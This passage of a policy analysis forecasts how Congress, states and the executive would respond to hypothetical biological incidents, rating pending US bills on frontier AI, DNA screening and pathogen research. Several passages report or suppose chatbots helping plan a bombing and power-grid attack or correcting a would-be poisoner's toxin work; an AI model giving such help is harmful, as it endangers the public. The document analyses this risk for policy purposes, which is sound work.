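| FRONTIER Act | Good if a frontier model gave the decisive help, poor otherwise. | Fair. The text is complete, but its two authors disagree about preemption. | Fair. Trahan will be in the majority but is unlikely to chair the committee. | Poor. The White House dislikes new rulemaking bodies, and many Democrats dislike preemption. | Fair. Democrats could pass it in the House alone, but not in the Senate. |
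| New York's ban on releasing dangerous models | Good if a frontier model gave the decisive help, poor otherwise. | Good. Both chambers passed it in 2025. | Poor. The governor had it removed that year. | Poor. Large technology companies lobbied against it. | Good until early June, when the session ends. |
| Risky Research Review Act (S. 854) | Good for an accident in federally funded work on a listed pathogen, poor for an attack. | Good. A Senate committee approved it without changes. | Poor. Paul loses his chairmanship and Peters leaves the Senate. | Fair. Opponents can point to the White House policy of July 2026. | Fair. It needs floor time from Democrats or a place in the defense bill. |
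| Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Good in its aim, which is to prevent biological and nuclear threats. | Poor. Nobody has published it. | Fair. Thune and Cruz lose control of the agenda but could bring Republican votes. | Poor. The two parties could not agree on it in September. | Poor. It has no bill number. |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Fair. The government would have tested the model but not necessarily kept it off the market. | Fair. It is a full bill, but a second law would have to follow. | Fair. Hawley and Blumenthal come from different parties. | Poor. The White House has kept testing voluntary. | Fair. It faces the same 60-vote hurdle. |
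| AI Kill Switch Act | Poor. In a poisoning, the model would have done what the user asked. | Fair. It is a full bill, but it covers only systems with large earnings. | Fair. Moran co-chairs the new AI caucus. | Fair. Paul blocked a similar Senate bill. | Fair. It could pass the House quickly, but one senator could delay it. |

H.R. 3029 comes first largely because it would impose no obligations, and for the same reason it would not have stopped any attack. The FRONTIER Act is stronger but harder to pass. In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill that anyone has introduced anywhere. He added that passing such a bill "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". An incident could quickly raise the bill's rating for fit from poor to good, but it would not resolve the dispute over state laws.

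After a biological incident, members of Congress would probably propose bills before investigators knew what had happened. They responded quickly to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 and for which OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Senator Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later.

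The four cases below all start on 1 February 2027, so the 30-day period ends on 3 March, the six-month period on 1 August, and the 18-month period in August 2028. Only the 18-month period includes the final votes on an annual defense bill, which Congress will probably hold in December 2027.

### A foiled plot with chatbot logs

Police arrest a man who has made a toxin at home but has hurt nobody. His laptop holds months of conversations in which a chatbot corrected his mistakes.

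In October 2026 a federal grand jury indicted an East Cleveland man over ricin, according to *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026). Prosecutors could charge him immediately. One of the charges was possession of a toxin by a restricted person, under a statute that Congress corrected in 2019.

The plot would be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk as the three state laws define it, but the developer would not have to report it. News coverage would focus on that gap if the company had noticed the man and kept quiet. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had closed the accounts of users who asked about making poisons and biological weapons but had not told the authorities, according to a Romanian summary (Mediafax, *WSJ*). No federal rule required OpenAI to report the users. People familiar with the exchanges could not say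 whether the users were serious or only testing the chatbot.

After an arrest, legislators would want to require AI companies to warn the police about a user who seems to be making a weapon. No federal bill with a published text clearly contains this duty. Cantwell's outline comes closest, and Trahan could add the duty to her revised bill. S. 5105, on sharing information about risks, would also gain support, as would S. 3741 if the suspect had ordered DNA. The Kill Switch Act would gain little support.

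Members of Congress already have some evidence that chatbots will help an attacker. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November that federal investigators posing as members of the public persuaded four popular chatbots to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. An arrest would add a suspect who intended to carry out an attack.

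By 3 March there would probably be criminal charges, a hearing, several new bills on reporting dangerous users, and promises from AI companies to call the police sooner. A federal law by 1 August is unlikely, partly because requiring companies to report customers raises privacy objections that requiring them to publish safety plans does not. New York has a better chance, since its June 2025 definition of a safety incident would probably have covered this plot. By August 2028 the most likely result is a reporting duty in one or two states, which Congress might copy into the defense bill.

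That forecast depends on the logs becoming public while people still care. Indian investigators opened a case against three men over a ricin plot in November 2025 and filed charges in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot* (2026). They used existing terrorism and weapons laws. If American prosecutors kept the logs secret for that long, most public attention would have faded before legislators could read them.

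### A small attack with a disputed AI role

Suppose instead that the man releases his toxin, killing two people and seriously injuring nine. He studied biology at university, and he used textbooks as well as a chatbot.

The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties, far more than the eleven in this attack. The developer might report the attack to the states as a precaution, but no sponsor could truthfully call it the kind of catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act or the state laws cover.

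The dispute over whether the man needed the chatbot might never be settled. To convict him, prosecutors must prove that he made and released the toxin, but they don't have to prove that he couldn't have done it alone. The developer would have a strong incentive to argue that he could have learned the same things from textbooks. Opponents of the AI bills could ask Congress to wait for the trial, and many members would find that reasonable.

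S. 3741 would have a better chance of passing if the attacker had ordered DNA, since the seller's records would show within days whether anyone had checked him. If he had extracted the toxin from a plant, the attack would resemble the ricin letters, which led to no new controls on suppliers.

If the attack involved no DNA order, the most likely outcome at all three dates is no new federal law. There would be an indictment and perhaps a hearing by 3 March. In the spring, a California legislator might propose lowering SB 53's threshold of 50, but a governor would be wary of rewriting the law over an attack that might have happened without AI.

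If the incident involved a DNA order, the House could pass H.R. 3029 again by 3 March, and the Senate could follow by 1 August. Mandatory screening would take longer because sponsors must reconcile S. 3741 with its House counterpart, and the best bill to attach it to would be the December 2027 defense bill. By then the White House's screening rules for federally funded researchers should be in full effect. Congress could extend those rules to private buyers instead of designing a new system, so a mandate by August 2028 is plausible, though far from certain.

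### A mass-casualty attack with proven AI help

In the Chicago attack imagined earlier, four people die, 56 are seriously injured, and there is general agreement that the model gave expert-level help. The CBRN clause would apply in all three states, and the developer would have to report to each. No state official could order the company to withdraw the model, and no federal statute on frontier models would apply.

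The Commerce Department would probably act before Congress did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Officials used export controls, which were not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a legal technology firm sued, members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

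Officials could try the same thing within days of seeing the Chicago attacker's conversations. A ban on foreign users would be an odd response to a domestic poisoning, and a company that challenged it might win. This would help the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors could offer the Secretary of Commerce a lawful way to do what he had just attempted. The attack would also help New York's release ban by providing strong evidence that such risks are not speculative. It would be hard to argue that the voluntary White House accord was sufficient, especially if the developer had signed it.

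Police in this case show the company the conversations on 24 February, so by 3 March Congress would have known about the AI's role for a week at most. By then it would probably not have passed a statute, though hearings, an executive measure and reintroduced bills are likely. If federal funding ran out in late March, leaders could try to add the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to the funding bill without the rest of the Act, since that section depends little on the others.

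By 1 August the House would probably have passed a bill based on the FRONTIER Act, and senators would be bargaining over state law. New York could have restored its release ban before its session ended in June if the governor no longer objected. Congress would more likely than not have passed a law on frontier models by August 2028. That law would probably require incident reports and outside audits and include some form of emergency power. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is less likely to survive, because both the companies and the White House would have reasons to resist it.

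This forecast deserves only modest confidence because the three earlier incidents that led to new laws each happened within two months of a larger attack on American soil, and the incident considered here would not.

### The same attack three weeks before Congress ends

If the attack happened on 14 December 2026 and the investigation took just as long, police would show the developer the conversations on 6 January 2027. By then this Congress would have ended and its pending bills would have lapsed. Members would spend the last 20 days of the session responding to a poisoning that nobody had publicly connected to an AI model.

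H.R. 3029 would be the best-placed federal bill, because the House has already passed it and the Senate could approve it unchanged by unanimous consent. But it would be a natural response only if the attacker had ordered DNA. The FRONTIER Act would have to get out of committee, through both chambers and past the president in less than three weeks. The president could also block any bill that arrived in the last days of the session by leaving it unsigned. Democrats would have a good reason to wait, since they could write the bill themselves in January.

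Reporting duties would also differ, because New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January, after the attack but five days before the company would see the conversations. The company could argue that those laws do not cover a December attack, but the 72-hour reporting period starts on the day it learns the facts, so reporting to all three states would be safer.

By mid-January, the attack would probably have led to an executive measure and a set of reintroduced bills waiting for committees to organize. Most committees could not consider the bills until about seven weeks after the attack, when some of the pressure would have faded. But the six-month mark would fall in mid-June, when the armed services committees expect to be writing the next defense bill. The prospects at 18 months are therefore only a little worse than for the February attack.

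### A laboratory accident with no AI role

In the last case, a university technician catches an altered virus during a federally funded experiment and infects about 20 people. No AI law applies, because no frontier model was involved and nobody made a weapon. Under S. 854, the researchers would have needed the new Board's approval for their funding if the virus was on the bill's list and the experiment fell within its definitions.

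Paul's argument would depend on whether the experiment had gone through independent review under the White House policy of July 2026. If the reviewers had approved it, he could say that the review had failed and that Congress should replace it with a stronger body. If the university had never submitted the experiment, the government could punish the university and keep its policy. S. 3741 might gain slightly, because it would order a review of federal biosafety powers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee would turn to the accident and have less time for the AI bills.

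By 3 March the funding agency would probably have stopped similar experiments, and the White House might have tightened its policy. The agencies responded similarly in 2014, and Congress took no further action. By 1 August Paul would have reintroduced his bill, but a Democratic chair would decide whether it got a vote. By August 2028 the most likely new law is a ban on certain research funding, written into a defense or spending bill. The House's defense bill for 2027 already contains such a ban for the Defense Department. An independent board is much less likely, because it would require a new agency and paperwork from thousands of scientists who do no dangerous work.

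A larger outbreak would not necessarily improve S. 854's chances of passing. If thousands of people fell ill before anyone traced the virus to the laboratory, scientists and officials might argue over its origin for years, and Congress might spend the first months on vaccines and hospitals.

### Four expectations about who would act first

Congress might be expected to regulate pathogens and DNA suppliers before AI companies, because after earlier incidents it restricted the people who made, held or shipped dangerous agents. The DNA bills also involve simpler facts, face weaker opponents and propose checks similar to those the president has already ordered. But biosecurity specialists no longer treat the subjects separately. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, discusses general-purpose AI models, biological data,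 biological AI tools and DNA screening in one chapter on prevention. If Congress took up such a package after an attack, it might regulate both industries at once.

Others expect a law on frontier models. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large AI developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that these measures could move quickly. Trahan's office also gathered reactions from people who seldom agree, including safety campaigners and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who wants "light-touch" rules. But sponsors tend to publish the friendly reactions. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that agreement was hard to reach while Trump still opposed regulation.

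Bullock expects that, without new legislation, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will deal with serious AI risks case by case, and his main example is June's export controls. Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new family of models to vetted partners, and in July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models. These measures may be less useful against biological weapons than they appear. Bullock describes the June order on reviewing new models as a program to evaluate their offensive cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department's separate testing agreements do cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, but companies join them voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

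The same article describes a familiar pattern: "Washington debates, states move, and Congress eventually responds". Lau and colleagues also suggest in their November roundup that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and have won full control of six more state governments. Bullock adds that frontier AI laws have been much easier to pass in states than in Washington. In December 2025 Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by ordering federal agencies to challenge them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and governors of both parties objected.

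The executive can act in days while a legislature needs months, so these expectations conflict less than they seem to. The executive would act first in most of the cases here. States would probably legislate before Congress after a foiled plot with chatbot logs, and possibly after an attack with proven AI help. Congress would be most likely to pass a biosecurity law before an AI law if the attacker had bought DNA. The executive would be most likely to act alone after a laboratory accident, because the agencies that fund the work can stop it themselves.

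### How the forecast could fail

Slow attribution is the most likely source of error, because identifying the bills that fit best requires knowing who caused the incident and how. The FBI took nearly seven years to name Bruce Ivins publicly as the sender of the anthrax letters. A suspect's use of AI can also remain unclear after an arrest. Montreal police alleged in late August that a teenager had used AI in the possible planning of a school attack, but the details were still secret when the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

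If police declined to say, two weeks after the incident, whether they had the suspect's devices, that would be an early sign that Congress was more likely to fund public health or pass DNA standards, since neither depends on whether police have the devices.

A narrower bill could replace a stronger one. If House leaders scheduled H.R. 3029 for a quick vote while S. 3741 was still in committee, members could tell voters they had acted on DNA sales, and the pressure for a mandate would fall. Another sign of this is a sponsor starting to call a bill a first step, as Bores did after New York removed its release ban.

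A bill may have to preempt state AI laws to pass. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, according to Bullock. Senate Republicans could demand it again in 2027, because Democrats will need four of their votes. A forecast that counted only the votes for safety rules would miss the Democrats who might withdraw their support over preemption.

Industry groups that had opposed a bill would probably start to endorse it at that point. The date when state laws would lose their force also matters, because the FRONTIER Act could leave a reporting gap in its first months. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, wants to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready. That would prevent the gap.

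A law that restates existing practice is the easiest kind to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The common ground Liccardo describes, disclosure and audits, fits that pattern. Such a law can have little effect. For example, Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms.

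The sign to look for is developers announcing before the final vote that they already meet the bill's requirements. A bill that set a minimum standard for biological safeguards would be harder for all of them to welcome.

*A bill written for a different incident* could also pass, because its sponsor may have it ready before the facts are known. The Kill Switch Act is the obvious candidate, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning another. According to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, and would make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations. The criminal provision could attract support after a mass poisoning, but the ban would not cover the chatbot involved unless it could improve itself. To test such a bill, reporters could ask its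 sponsor what it would have required of the developer, the DNA supplier or the laboratory on the day before the incident.
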